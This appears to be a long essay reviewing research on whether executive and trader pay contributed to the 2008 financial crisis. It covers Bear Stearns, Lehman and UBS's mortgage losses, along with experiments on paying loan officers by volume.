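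Even the weaker conclusion counts against the view that banks failed because their chief executives owned too few shares. But it does not rule out risk-shifting, as Fahlenbrach and Stulz acknowledge. They cite research by Crawford, Ezzell and Miles, who found that after an earlier round of deregulation, the link between chief executives' pay and their banks' performance strengthened most at banks with little capital. Crawford and colleagues took this as a sign that deposit insurance was encouraging risk-taking.

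### Bonuses and options

Much of the public criticism was about bonuses. The average chief executive in the sample received a cash bonus 2.8 times his salary, though the median was 0.9 times. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses relative to salary had lower returns in the crisis, which at first seems to support the critics.

The link between large bonuses and worse performance disappeared when Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared banks of similar size and valuation. They measured valuation by the book-to-market ratio, the accounting value of a bank's equity divided by its stock market value. The banks that paid large bonuses probably did worse because of other things they had in common. However, if a bonus scheme encouraged a bank to grow quickly by taking risks, the bank's size would be partly a result of the scheme, and comparing banks of the same size would hide some of the harm.

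On average, banks also paid about 40% of the annual bonus in shares or similar awards that executives could not sell for several years.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks did worse if their chief executives gained more from volatility, although options looked more dangerous in theory because they reward it. The incentive was also fairly small. The median chief executive would have gained $53,100 from a 1% increase in volatility, about a ninth of the gain from a 1% rise in the share price. The true incentive was larger, because this sum covers only options, and shares in a heavily indebted bank also behave somewhat like options.

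Luo and Song (2012), in *CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis*, reached a different conclusion by measuring the total value of each chief executive's options. Among 242 listed banks between 1993 and 2011, those whose chief executives held more options took more risk but performed no better. They were also more likely to fail in the crisis. Only options that the chief executive could already exercise had this effect, which fits the idea that being able to cash in soon encourages risk.

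An earlier boom may also explain some of the link. Options become valuable when a bank's shares have risen a long way, and among large banks, the shares that rose most in 2006 tended to fall furthest afterwards. Luo and Song's results therefore give some support to short-termism but do not rule out either of the other explanations.

### Who sold before the crash

To see whether chief executives kept the shares they held at the end of 2006, Fahlenbrach and Stulz checked the trades that executives must report to the American securities regulator. Chief executives sold about 2% of their shares in most quarters of 2007 and 2008, and new awards roughly replaced those. More than three-quarters reported no sales except those connected with using options. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no reported transaction in which a chief executive used derivatives to protect against a fall in the share price.

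The average chief executive lost $31.5m on his shares, about half of what they were worth at the end of 2006. A few very large losses raise that average, and the median loss was $5.1m. The share of options already granted by banks that would have been worthless if used at once rose from 12% at the end of 2006 to about 70% at the end of 2008.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude from this that chief executives did not knowingly sacrifice the long run for the short run. Their argument assumes that share prices reflect a bank's long-term prospects reasonably well, and they accept that it is weaker if prices do not. In that case, a chief executive might have expanded in subprime mortgages because he feared that investors would punish slow growth or that he would lose his job. He would have been acting for the short term and still have lost a large sum on his shares.

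Some insiders may have sold earlier. *Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis* (Bebchuk, 2012) cites a study by Cziraki which found that insiders at the banks most exposed to subprime mortgages sold more of their shares from the middle of 2006. This is compatible with the findings of Fahlenbrach and Stulz, whose record of trades begins in 2007 and averages over many banks that had little to do with subprime lending. The sales are some evidence against honest error at the most exposed banks, because the sellers had good access to information. The evidence would be stronger if they had also sold unusually large fractions of their holdings.

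### A billion-dollar loss and a net gain

Lehman and Bear Stearns became the standard examples of firms whose executives lost heavily along with them. Bear Stearns hurriedly sold itself to JP Morgan in March 2008, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy that September. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009) calculated in *The Wages of Failure* that the top five executives at each firm, as a group, had taken out about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman since 2000, excluding salaries.

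Some of that money came from selling shares that the executives already owned in 2000, so Bebchuk and colleagues also estimated the value of those initial holdings. The table shows the results after subtracting that value, in millions of January 2009 dollars. The net results were calculated from unrounded figures.

| 2000–2008 | Cayne (Bear Stearns) | Four others (Bear Stearns) | Fuld (Lehman) | Four others (Lehman) |
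|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 88 | 239 | 62 | 102 |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | 289 | 817 | 461 | 389 |
| Holdings left after the collapse | 12 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Less holdings at the start | −360 | −438 | −301 | −300 |
| Net result | +28 | +636 | +222 | +191 |

The two teams made net gains of about $660m and $410m, while shareholders who had held their shares since 2000 lost most of their money. The estimated gains are probably a little low, because Bebchuk and colleagues counted pay as zero in years when the firms did not have to disclose it and valued some of the Lehman executives' initial holdings at later, higher prices.

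The large losses were also real. They look so different because people measured them from the top of the market. Fuld's shares were worth $931m in early 2007 and practically nothing by September 2008. If he had sold them all at the peak, he would have taken out roughly $1.45 billion over the whole period. He actually took out $523m, still well above the $301m he had at the start.

Bear Stearns is a less clear case than it appears from its team's total, because Cayne's net gain was only $28m, on a stake worth $360m at the start, and nearly all of the team's gain went to the other four executives. He sold 2.7 million shares between 2000 and 2007 and still held 5.7 million when the firm collapsed. Without his cash bonuses he would have ended the period about $60m behind, even with the new shares the firm gave him. Fuld, by contrast, had sold more shares than he had left, and would have finished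 well ahead without any bonus.

Bear Stearns and Lehman tied bonuses closely to their latest results. Bear Stearns' pay committee cited record profits and a 37% rise in the share price when it set bonuses for 2006. Lehman paid its top five executives about $16m in cash bonuses for 2007, the year before it went bankrupt, and gave "maintaining the Firm's strong risk controls" as one of the reasons. Neither firm could take bonuses back when the profits they were based on disappeared.

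### What the two figures imply about motive

The losses are good evidence that in 2007 the executives did not expect their firms to fail soon. Nobody who thought that his firm would probably fail within a year or so would have kept hundreds of millions of dollars in its shares, at least if he could sell them. But the losses are weaker evidence that the executives were unaware of a small risk of failure. A share with a small chance of becoming worthless can still be worth holding if it rises enough in other years. Most people would hesitate to keep their whole fortune in such a share, but an executive who had already taken out hundreds of millions could more easily accept the risk.

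The net gains show the incentives the executives had when they made the decisions that later brought down their firms. Both teams sold more shares than they bought in every year from 2000 to 2008, so they gained from a high share price in any of those years. Both firms generally made executives wait five years to sell new awards, but this gave little protection because most of these executives had served so long that older awards became free to sell each year.

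The executives therefore had a reason to care about short-term results, but Bebchuk and colleagues say their figures cannot establish whether the executives acted on it. Over-optimistic executives would have taken the same risks whatever their pay, and some people care about more than money. The study makes short-termism more plausible but does not rule out honest error. It also does not rule out risk-shifting, since an executive who has already cashed out a fortune has less to fear from a loss that would fall largely on creditors.

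### Share sales at the largest banks

Two failed firms are a poor sample, because anyone looking for bad incentives would start with them. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2011) covers 14 of the largest American financial institutions over the same years, including Wells Fargo and JP Morgan, which survived, as well as Lehman, Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG.

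Bhagat and Bolton explain how an executive could profit from a bad investment even if he owned many shares. A trading strategy might have six equally likely results each year. Five of them bring in $500 million and the sixth loses $5 billion, so the strategy loses an average of $417 million a year. Investors wrongly believe that the worst result is a loss of $1 billion, in which case the strategy would gain an average of $250 million a year. The share price therefore rises when the bank adopts the strategy, and the chief executive sells shares at the higher price. The strategy has about a 58% chance of getting through three years without a loss, which would give him time to sell many of his shares.

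They also found that chief executives were 30 times as likely to sell their bank's shares as to buy them in the market, and that the value of their sales was about 100 times the value of their purchases. We can learn little from these ratios. A bank pays its chief executive partly in shares, so he hardly needs to buy any, and even an innocent one would sell some to avoid having all his wealth in one company.

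Bhagat and Bolton's main test has a similar weakness. They reason that if the losses were a surprise, executives and long-term shareholders should both have lost money over the whole period, whereas if incentives were bad, executives should have made a profit. But an executive who sold some shares every year for ordinary reasons would also have made an overall profit, even if nobody foresaw the crash.

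Bhagat and Bolton also made a more useful comparison, with 49 banks that received government capital later and 37 that received none. According to Luo and Song, chief executives of the largest banks took out much more money than those at the other banks, and their shareholders had lower returns. The Baseline Scenario's *What Did Bank CEOs Know And When Did They Know It?* (2011) adds that chief executives of the smallest banks sold few shares relative to their purchases. This pattern fits short-termism, but it fits risk-shifting equally well, because the largest banks also had more subprime business and a better chance of a rescue.

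Bhagat and Bolton wrote in the 2011 version of their study that incentives from executive pay "led to" excessive risk-taking. In the published version, *Financial crisis and bank executive incentive compensation* (2014), they wrote that the incentives "are correlated with" it, a more cautious wording that describes the evidence better.

### Whether pay caused the risk

Even a firm link between high pay and risk might run in the opposite direction. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, argue that risky firms have to pay more because working for them is riskier. A manager with a stake in a volatile firm cannot be sure what the stake will be worth, and will want extra pay to accept it. In their model the manager's total pay is

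T = ū + c(a) + (γ/2) β²σ²

The first term, ū, is what the manager could get elsewhere, and c(a) compensates him for effort a. The last term is the extra pay for bearing risk, which rises with his dislike of risk (γ), his share of the firm's results (β) and the variance of those results (σ²). If one firm's results are twice as volatile as another's and its manager has the same share and the same dislike of risk, this extra pay must be four times as large.

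A risky firm could avoid some of this cost by giving its manager a smaller stake. Cheng and colleagues argue that such firms often do not want to, because a manager's effort makes more difference there. The best stake for shareholders to offer is

β* = 1 / [1 + γσ²c″ / h²]

Here h is how much an extra unit of effort adds to the firm's output, and c″ is how quickly further effort becomes harder. If h² rises in proportion to σ², the best stake stays the same, but total pay has to rise.

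They tested this on American financial firms from 1992 to 2008. They compared each firm's pay for its top five managers with pay at firms of a similar size and type. Bear Stearns, Lehman, AIG and the mortgage lender Countrywide consistently paid more than expected, while Wells Fargo did not. They measured risk by the volatility of a firm's shares and by its beta, which is how strongly the share price moves with the stock market. Beta can reveal some tail risks that ordinary volatility misses, because a firm that has in effect sold insurance against a crash does well until the market falls.

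Firms that had been riskier in the past paid more. A beta one standard deviation higher was associated with pay 0.27 standard deviations higher. Managers of risky firms owned roughly the same stakes as other managers, and risky firms were more productive, as the theory requires.

Cheng and colleagues used past risk, in some tests going back to when the firm first listed its shares, because this year's pay cannot have caused it. This solves only part of the problem, since they also found that firms which paid unusually well tended to do so year after year. If a firm had always rewarded risk generously, its old pay policy could have caused its old risk.

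They have a better argument against the idea that managers had escaped their shareholders' control. Risk and pay were not linked to the usual measures of how well managers are protected from shareholders, and institutional investors owned more of the risky, high-paying firms. These firms did extremely well in good markets and extremely badly in poor ones, whereas firms run for their managers' benefit should do poorly most of the time.

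This makes it likely that many shareholders knew they were buying risk and wanted it. The study is therefore evidence against the kind of short-termism that harms unwilling shareholders. It cannot distinguish honest error from risk-shifting, because shareholders might want a risk either on its merits or because somebody else would bear part of the loss. It also does not show that pay had no influence on managers, who still chose which risks to take once they had the job.

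### The debate between Stulz and Bebchuk

In early 2012 the World Bank invited Stulz and Bebchuk to debate on its finance blog whether executive pay had contributed to the crisis. Much of the exchange was about what would count as a bad incentive.

Bebchuk distinguished two faults in bankers' pay. The first, which corresponds to short-termism, was that executives could make money from short-term profits and share prices and keep it when the gains vanished. The second, which corresponds to risk-shifting, was that their pay was tied to shareholders' results but not to the losses of bondholders or of the government that insured the deposits.

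In his opening statement, the World Bank's *CEO pay at banks is not to blame for the credit crisis*, Stulz relied on the results from the 95 banks. He argued that if poor incentives had caused the losses, banks whose chief executives had more at stake should have done better. He added that if shareholders wanted more risk than was good for the economy, "the problem was not compensation but the incentives of shareholders".

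Bebchuk replied in *Lucian Bebchuk's Response on Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis* that the size of a shareholding does not test either of his complaints, because short-termism depends on how soon an executive can sell, and a large stake does nothing to protect bondholders. If anything, he said, risk-shifting would predict worse results at banks whose chief executives owned more. His reply answers Stulz's claim that the evidence is inconsistent with poor incentives, but it does not by itself show that poor incentives did any damage.

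Bebchuk cited studies of risk as positive evidence. Bhattacharyya and Purnanandam found more risk at banks where the chief executive's pay was more sensitive to short-term earnings per share, which supports the short-termism explanation. Tung and Wang found less risk at banks that owed their chief executive more money, for example in pensions. This supports the risk-shifting explanation, because such a chief executive is partly a creditor of the bank. In both cases, though, a cautious bank might have chosen a cautious kind of pay.

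Stulz responded in the World Bank's *Executive Compensation* by asking why Fuld would hold about $950m in Lehman if he knew that he was taking excessive risks. Fuld had sold about $470m of shares by the end of 2006, a third of what he could have held, which Stulz thought was normal for someone who wanted to diversify. Stulz described the remaining $950m as vested, meaning that Fuld was free to sell it. This is doubtful, because Bebchuk and colleagues wrote in their notes that they could confirm only that at least 4.6 million of his 10.8 million shares had vested by January 2008. Even those were worth nearly $400m at the peak price, so Stulz's question still needs an answer, but it is a weaker objection than the $950m figure suggests.

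Stulz also pointed to the highly rated mortgage securities on which banks lost heavily. These securities had looked extremely safe before the crisis, so more cautious executives might have bought even more of them. If the executives believed the ratings, this is a strong argument that the losses came from honest error. The argument would fail at any bank where the people buying the securities had reason to doubt the ratings.

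Stulz and Bebchuk disagreed more about pay than about risk-shifting. Stulz accepted that a risk can increase shareholders' wealth and still be excessive because it endangers the financial system. He said better governance cannot prevent such risks and that rules must make banks bear the cost. Bebchuk wanted to tie executives' pay to the value of the bank's bonds as well as its shares. Both positions can hold even if managers did not cheat their shareholders.

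Comparisons between banks may never settle how much pay contributed to their losses. Bebchuk pointed out that nearly all banks paid their executives in broadly similar ways. A bad incentive shared by every bank could have done great harm without making any bank look worse than its rivals. This is a reasonable explanation for the weak results of such comparisons, but it also makes his view harder to disprove.

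Stulz himself pointed out another gap in the data. American companies must publish what they pay their top executives, but researchers had no comparable figures for traders. He added that a bonus is only part of a trader's incentive. A trader whose bank charges him more to fund risky positions will behave very differently from one who can borrow at the bank's ordinary rate whatever he buys.

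## UBS's mortgage trading before 2008

The kind of evidence about traders that Stulz missed exists for at least one bank, UBS. By April 2008 UBS had written down $37.4 billion, the most that any bank had reported up to then, according to AP's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008). That month it published a report to its shareholders on what its traders had bought, how they had funded it and how the bank had set their bonuses. Its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, published its own findings in September in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

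The two accounts are not fully independent. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the shareholder report summarises a longer report by UBS's general counsel and internal auditors. The regulator based its investigation partly on that longer report. The auditors had not warned about subprime securities in any of their reviews of the investment bank, and the regulator admits that supervisors missed the danger too. The auditors and the regulator therefore both had some reason to find that the losses were hard to foresee. UBS's admissions about pay are easier to believe, because they made the bank look worse.

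### What the mortgage desk bought

One desk in UBS's investment bank made collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. It bought bonds backed by mortgages, held them until it had enough for a deal, and divided the claims on the pool into layers. The bottom layer took the first losses. The top layer, called "super senior", would lose money only after losses had wiped out the layers below it, and had the highest credit rating, AAA.

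The desk earned fees of about 1.25% to 1.5% on CDOs made from lower-ranking mortgage bonds, but only 0.3% to 0.5% on those made from high-grade bonds. *UBS and the pay problem* (2008) reprints these figures from the shareholder report's conclusions on pay. At those rates, a $1 billion deal would bring in $12.5m to $15m with lower-ranking bonds and $3m to $5m with high-grade ones.

Super senior layers paid so little interest that outside investors did not much want them, and the desk kept them. By the summer of 2007 UBS held about $50 billion of them. Besides keeping its own unsold layers, it had bought $20.8 billion of the total from other firms, according to a passage of the shareholder report quoted in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

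### How a thin margin became a bonus

The desk wanted these securities because it could borrow cheaply. UBS had an excellent credit rating, and until the summer of 2007 it lent money to all its businesses on the same terms, whatever they planned to buy. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that these terms were better than rival banks gave their own traders. The desk could also use money that UBS had borrowed for a short time to buy securities that might take years to repay.

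A carry trade means borrowing at a low rate to hold something that pays slightly more. Suppose the margin on super seniors was 0.2% a year after hedging costs, a figure invented for illustration. A $1 billion holding would earn only $2m a year, but a $50 billion holding would earn $100m. A 1% fall in the value of the larger holding would wipe out five years of that profit.

The desk used two kinds of hedge against such a fall. One was insurance on individual securities from specialist bond insurers, which were more likely to fail if CDOs lost value. The other, known inside the bank as AMPS, covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses on a position. UBS based that level on past price movements, and the desk treated the position as fully hedged. AMPS cost less than the insurance, so it left more profit to count towards bonuses.

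UBS measured its trading risk mainly by value at risk, which estimates how much a position could lose over a short period in all but the most extreme cases. The estimate is usually based on past prices. A super senior position with an AAA rating and a hedge added nothing to value at risk. Reports to senior managers left out positions the bank considered hedged, so most of the $50 billion did not appear in them. Most business lines had no cap on the total amount they could hold, and the securities required very little regulatory capital.

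UBS recorded the profit on many deals on the first day, so a later fall in value did not directly affect the traders' bonuses. It based those bonuses on revenue after staff costs, "with no formal account taken of the quality or sustainability of those earnings", according to a passage reprinted in *UBS and the pay problem*. The calculation did not distinguish between returns due to a trader's skill and returns due to the bank's cheap funding. Senior staff received more of their pay in deferred shares, but successful traders still received large bonuses, which could not fall below zero. Some of the people responsible left with large cash payments. The regulator called these payments "irritating" but accepted that the recipients' contracts entitled them to the money.

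### The write-downs

UBS wrote down $18.7 billion for 2007 and another $19 billion in the first three months of 2008, according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. By mid-2008 the total was $42.8 billion. The 2007 shares in the table come from several news and blog accounts of UBS's report, and the later figures come from the regulator.

| Source of loss | Share of 2007 write-downs | Write-downs to mid-2008 |
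|---|---|---|
| Super senior securities | about 50% | $21.7bn (51%) |
| Dillon Read Capital Management | about 15% | $9.4bn (22%) |
| Liquidity reserve, stored mortgage bonds and other | about 35% | $11.7bn (27%) |

The super senior write-downs were about 43% of the $50 billion position. At the hypothetical margin of 0.2% a year, recovering them would take more than 200 years of profit. Positions with the 2% to 4% hedge accounted for about 63% of the super senior losses by the end of 2007.

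In 2006 UBS set up Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment business inside the bank, partly so that wealthy clients could put money into riskier strategies. The last row of the table is less certain than the others because the regulator's summary does not break it down clearly.

UBS kept its liquidity reserve in securities it expected to be able to sell quickly in an emergency. According to *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, the bank started buying American asset-backed securities for the reserve in 2002 or 2003, after its credit department lowered its rating of Japan and the bank had to sell Japanese government bonds. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* attributes about a tenth of the 2007 write-downs to this portfolio. UBS had assumed that it could sell the securities within a month at an acceptable price, but in the crisis it could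 not.

### How luck can pass for skill

UBS treated profits as evidence of skill and paid for them accordingly. Rajan had warned in 2005 that steady profits can instead come from a hidden risk of rare but large losses. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) calculates how much of the pay meant for skilled managers an unskilled manager could collect.

Suppose a manager with no skill runs a $100m fund and each year makes a bet that either adds 4% or loses everything. For the bet to be fair, its expected payoff must equal the stake, so the chance p of winning satisfies p × 1.04 = 1, which makes p about 96%. The chance of winning five years in a row is 1/1.04⁵, or about 82%.

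An investor might hope to identify such managers by waiting. The last column of the table is for a case in which half of all managers are unskilled and make this bet, while the other half really can earn 4% a year without risk.

| Years watched | Chance that an unskilled manager has had no loss | Unskilled managers as a share of those with no loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 45% |
| 10 | 68% | 40% |
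| 20 | 46% | 31% |
| 40 | 21% | 17% |

Nearly a third of managers with perfect twenty-year records are unskilled. An unskilled manager's chance of an unbroken record would take about 76 years to fall to 5%, and few careers last that long.

Now suppose the manager receives 20% of each year's gain, or $0.8m, and the investors withdraw the rest, so the fund stays at $100m. Over five years, a skilled manager earns $4m. An unskilled manager, who adds no value, can expect about $3.56m, or 89% as much. If the investors hold back all bonuses until the end of the fifth year and cancel them if the fund collapses before then, the unskilled manager can still expect $3.29m.

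A penalty for losses would work better, but one large enough to deter the unskilled manager would also leave the skilled one with no reason to take the job. If the manager had to pay 20% of any loss, the unskilled manager would expect to earn nothing. But losing the whole fund would then cost him $20m, and investors would want to see that money set aside before they trusted him with the fund. A skilled manager would have to set aside the same sum, and could earn the same $0.8m a year by investing it himself at 4%.

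Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using only their past returns. Postponing bonuses or taking them back, as many banks had to do after 2009, does not stop managers from gaming the scheme unless investors can also see what they hold and how they trade. UBS was better placed than an outside investor because it owned the positions and could have examined them at any time, but its reports to senior managers did not show what it most needed to see.

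The argument does not depend on what the manager believes. A manager who thinks a 4% margin is risk-free will produce the same record, and receive the same bonus, as one who knows it is a bet.

### Who raised doubts, and when

UBS's senior managers were already discussing limits on the growth of the balance sheet in 2005. That August, Rajan presented his warning at a conference of central bankers. Kohn (2005), then a Federal Reserve governor, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. Like UBS's traders, he was confident, and his view drew heavily on what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", which rested on faith in private interest and technological change.

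People inside UBS were questioning Dillon Read's performance within six months of its launch in June 2006. Some rival banks began to reduce their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006. From the start of 2007, UBS's bond analysts, who worked separately from the traders, questioned whether models could value subprime securities properly. One of their presentations to investors was titled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But the analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer, and gave no warning about them.

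The internal auditors gave the most specific warning. While examining Dillon Read's losses, they told the bank's risk committee that the top layers of a CDO could suddenly lose their protection in a falling market, unlike corporate or government bonds with the same rating. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that anyone followed this up. The risk committee did ask for a detailed study of whether the investment bank was running similar risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

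In March 2007 the committee rejected a request for hard limits on the balance sheet. At the end of May the fixed-income managers wrote a paper predicting considerable growth in their business and calling for higher risk limits. They were still adding super senior positions that quarter. According to the regulator, UBS did not know the size and nature of its exposure until August.

### What the traders believed

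UBS's defenders can say that the desk trusted the credit ratings and the risk models, as almost everyone did. The regulator found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks "for the sole purpose of obtaining a higher bonus", or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The desk's buying in the second quarter of 2007 supports this, since traders who expected the market to collapse would have had little reason to buy more. UBS's traders believed they could sell or hedge the whole $50 billion at short notice.

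There is also little sign of deliberate risk-shifting. UBS's board and top executives set the investment bank ambitious profit targets but were cautious about the risks they could see, and repeatedly turned down requests for higher limits. The public eventually took on some of the risk. In October 2008 the Swiss National Bank created a fund to take over up to $60 billion of UBS's bad assets, a limit it later cut to $39.1 billion, as Risk.net reported in *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*. Nothing in the two reports suggests that anyone at UBS had counted on this, though a bank's lawyers would be unlikely to disclose it if someone had.

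The traders' beliefs are best described as honest mistakes, but the bank as a whole had less excuse. UBS could have added up its subprime holdings, collected better data on when lenders had made the underlying mortgages, or asked what would happen if losses exceeded 4%. Its risk staff had tried harsher assumptions in their models but discarded them as unrealistic. The traders' bonuses gave them little reason to ask for such checks.

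The controllers had reasons not to challenge the desk. Traders pressed them for quick approvals and found their checks tedious, and the approval process for the AMPS hedges began only after the desk held the securities. According to Lanka Business Online, UBS admitted that its market risk controllers had not challenged the desk enough.

UBS listed pay as one of several contributing factors and did not try to weigh them, so Euromoney's *Editors letter* went further than the evidence when it called pay the heart of the matter. UBS's subprime traders had no special pay arrangements, and if Bebchuk is right that most banks paid in similar ways, pay alone cannot explain why UBS lost so much more than most. Cheap internal funding explains the difference better, although it did so much damage partly because UBS counted the resulting margin as profit when it calculated bonuses.

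A higher charge for funding risky or hard-to-sell securities could have removed that margin without any change to the bonus rules. UBS introduced a new charge of this kind in the second and third quarters of 2007, after the desk had built up most of its position.

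## Loan officers paid by volume

Comparisons between banks leave it unclear whether pay changes decisions. Better evidence comes from loan officers, who decide whether to approve loan applications. A bank in the United States and a group of researchers in India each changed how some loan officers were paid, which made it possible to see the effect on lending.

### A bonus trial in New England

Agarwal and Ben-David (2018), in *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, studied a trial at one of the largest American commercial banks. The bank's New England division, which lent to small businesses, had long paid its loan officers a fixed salary. In 2004 the division's managers decided to try paying by results, as rival lenders did. From January 2005 more than 130 officers, about half of the total, received 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the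 dollars they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they reached decisions. To protect loan quality, the bank withheld the bonus from officers if reviewers faulted more than 5% of their approvals.

The bank still ran two personnel computer systems after a merger in 2001, and it introduced the bonus for everyone on one of them. The officers were not chosen at random, but in 2004 the two groups had handled similar applications and made similar loans, so the officers who stayed on salary show roughly what would have happened without the bonus.

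| | Salary group, 2004 | Salary group, 2005 | Bonus group, 2004 | Bonus group, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications approved | 44.9% | 51.2% | 43.6% | 59.2% |
| Average loan | $225,000 | $253,000 | $216,000 | $301,000 |
| Loans larger than the applicant requested | 3.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 17.4% |
| Loans in default within a year | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

Approvals rose by 15.6 percentage points in the bonus group and by 6.3 points in the salary group, so the bonus seems to have added about 9 points. After allowing for differences between officers and between months, Agarwal and Ben-David estimate that the bonus increased the number of loans by about 31% and their average size by about 15%. The managers had hoped that officers would find new customers, but applications neither increased nor improved. Officers approved more of the people who were applying anyway, and often lent them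 more than they had asked for.

A loan counted as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within a year. Agarwal and Ben-David's summary reports a 24% increase in defaults, which matches the rise in the default rate from 4.2% to 5.2%. Their regressions estimate the increase at 1.2 percentage points, or 28% of the salary group's rate.

Judged by the recorded facts, the loans in the bonus group looked as safe as the others. Agarwal and Ben-David infer that the officers ignored bad signs that do not appear in a credit score, such as an unconvincing answer in an interview. Nobody can observe this "soft" information directly, so the inference rests on the defaults that the recorded facts do not explain. It is plausible because officers on the bonus gave more weight to credit scores in their decisions and less to their own risk ratings.

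The bonus also made defaults harder to predict. Agarwal and Ben-David built a statistical model from the 2004 loans. It predicted the salary group's 2005 defaults reasonably well but failed for the bonus group, mainly on loans that were unusually large for the borrower. A bank that used such a model to judge the scheme would have thought its lending was as safe as before.

One possible remedy is to approve loans based on a score instead of the loan officer's judgement. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, by Berg, Puri and Rocholl, examines a lender that did this while still paying its officers by volume. When an application scored below the cut-off, officers increasingly resubmitted it until it passed. Loans that needed more attempts were more likely to default.

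The New England trial changed the officers' duties as well as their pay, and they knew that managers were watching. Novelty does not seem to explain the results, because the effects on approvals and loan size did not fade during the year. The bank's risk managers checked the results every month. Early in 2006 they reported that defaults were higher than expected and recommended ending the scheme, and the bank put everybody back on salary. It could do so because the damage appeared within months, whereas a tail risk would have produced much less evidence in that time.

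### Indian loan officers under three contracts

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, had more control over the conditions. They recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks, with a median of ten years' experience, and asked them to judge 676 real applications for unsecured small business loans of roughly $3,000 to $10,000. A lender had already processed all the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, but the officers saw only what the lender had known when it decided.

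Each session had six files: four loans that the borrowers had repaid, one that had defaulted and one application that the lender had turned down. The researchers assigned a contract at random for each session, and the officers made 14,675 decisions in total. The payments in the table are in rupees, and the typical officer earned about 125 rupees an hour at the time. The results are simple averages for sessions with immediate payment.

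| | Baseline contract | Penalty contract | Volume contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment if the officer approves and the borrower repays | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Payment if the officer approves and the borrower defaults | 0 | −100 | 20 |
| Payment if the officer declines | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Applications approved | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Defaulting loans correctly declined | 28% | 39% | 19% |
| Lender's profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |

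If a borrower will default with probability p, an officer who cares only about the payment will approve the loan under the baseline contract when 20 × (1 − p) is more than 10, that is, when p is below 50%. Under the penalty contract, the officer will approve it when 50 × (1 − p) − 100p is more than zero, that is, when p is below a third. Under the volume contract, the officer should approve every application without reviewing it.

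The officers still declined 16% of applications under the volume contract. Cole and colleagues think the officers didn't approve more because they were concerned about their careers and reputations. Older officers, who had less of a career ahead of them, examined the files less thoroughly.

Cole and colleagues measured effort by how much of each file an officer read. Officers read about five sections on average, and those on the penalty contract read about 0.4 more. In half of the sessions, officers had to pay for most of the file out of an allowance they could otherwise keep. In those sessions, officers on the penalty contract spent over 50% more on information than those on the baseline contract. The volume contract had no reliable effect on effort, so it mainly changed which loans officers were willing to approve.

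In some sessions, the officers had to wait three months for the same payments, and the extra spending on information under the penalty contract disappeared. Profits were lower too, but that difference could have been due to chance. Delay also seems to have weakened the harmful effect of the volume contract. In the sessions with paid information, that contract reduced profit per approved loan by $166 compared with the baseline when officers were paid at once, and by only $55 when they had to wait. The difference between these effects is on the edge of statistical significance.

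The usual argument for deferring bonuses is that a bank can wait to see whether a loan goes bad before it pays. The experiment did not measure this main benefit, because the researchers already knew how each loan had turned out and even the immediate payments reflected the true result. It did measure a drawback of deferral, which is that people respond less to money they will get later.

Cole and colleagues also tested something close to a clawback. They gave some officers on the penalty contract 200 rupees at the start of a session, just enough to cover the most they could lose in penalties, and took money back for bad decisions. These officers appeared to put more effort into reviewing the files than others on the penalty contract, but again the difference could have been due to chance. The lender's profit hardly changed.

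The claim that pay changed how risky the loans looked to the officers is more striking but doubtful. The officers gave each application a score for credit quality, which did not affect their pay, and those on the volume contract gave somewhat higher scores on average. If they believed those scores, it would be hard to tell self-interest from honest error, as it is for UBS's traders. But the difference in scores practically vanished when Cole and colleagues controlled for the officer and the loan.

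### Whether the extra loans lost money

Neither trial proves that paying by volume lost money overall. In India, lending was profitable on average under every contract, so approving more loans made up for approving worse ones. Profit per application, counting declined applications as zero, was $530 under the baseline contract, $555 under the volume contract and $576 under the penalty contract. These figures favor the volume contract because they leave out applications that the original lender had turned down. Officers on the volume contract approved 71% of those applications, compared with 49% on the baseline contract, and nobody knows whether the borrowers would have repaid.

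Agarwal and Ben-David do not estimate the American bank's profit, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Without the bonus, the group would have made about 2,810 loans in 2005 instead of 3,680, and at the salary group's default rate about 121 would have defaulted instead of 192. If the 870 extra loans account for all 71 extra defaults, about 8% of them defaulted within a year. Assuming for illustration that the bank lost 40% of the money on each default, it would break even on the extra loans if it earned about 3.6% on the ones that were repaid or still current. A bank charging interest of nearly 10% might well have managed that in a good year. Later defaults would raise the break-even return, and a recession could raise it a lot.

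The loan officers were also junior staff who handled small loans and owned little or none of the bank. The trials show that such staff respond to their pay scheme, but cannot show why a board would adopt a bad scheme or keep one after seeing the results. Evidence on top executives is much more mixed.

### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank, paid for volume throughout its mortgage business. It had $300 billion of assets when it failed in 2008, making it the largest bank to fail in American history. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) uses the bank as a case study and lists "destructive compensation" among its findings.

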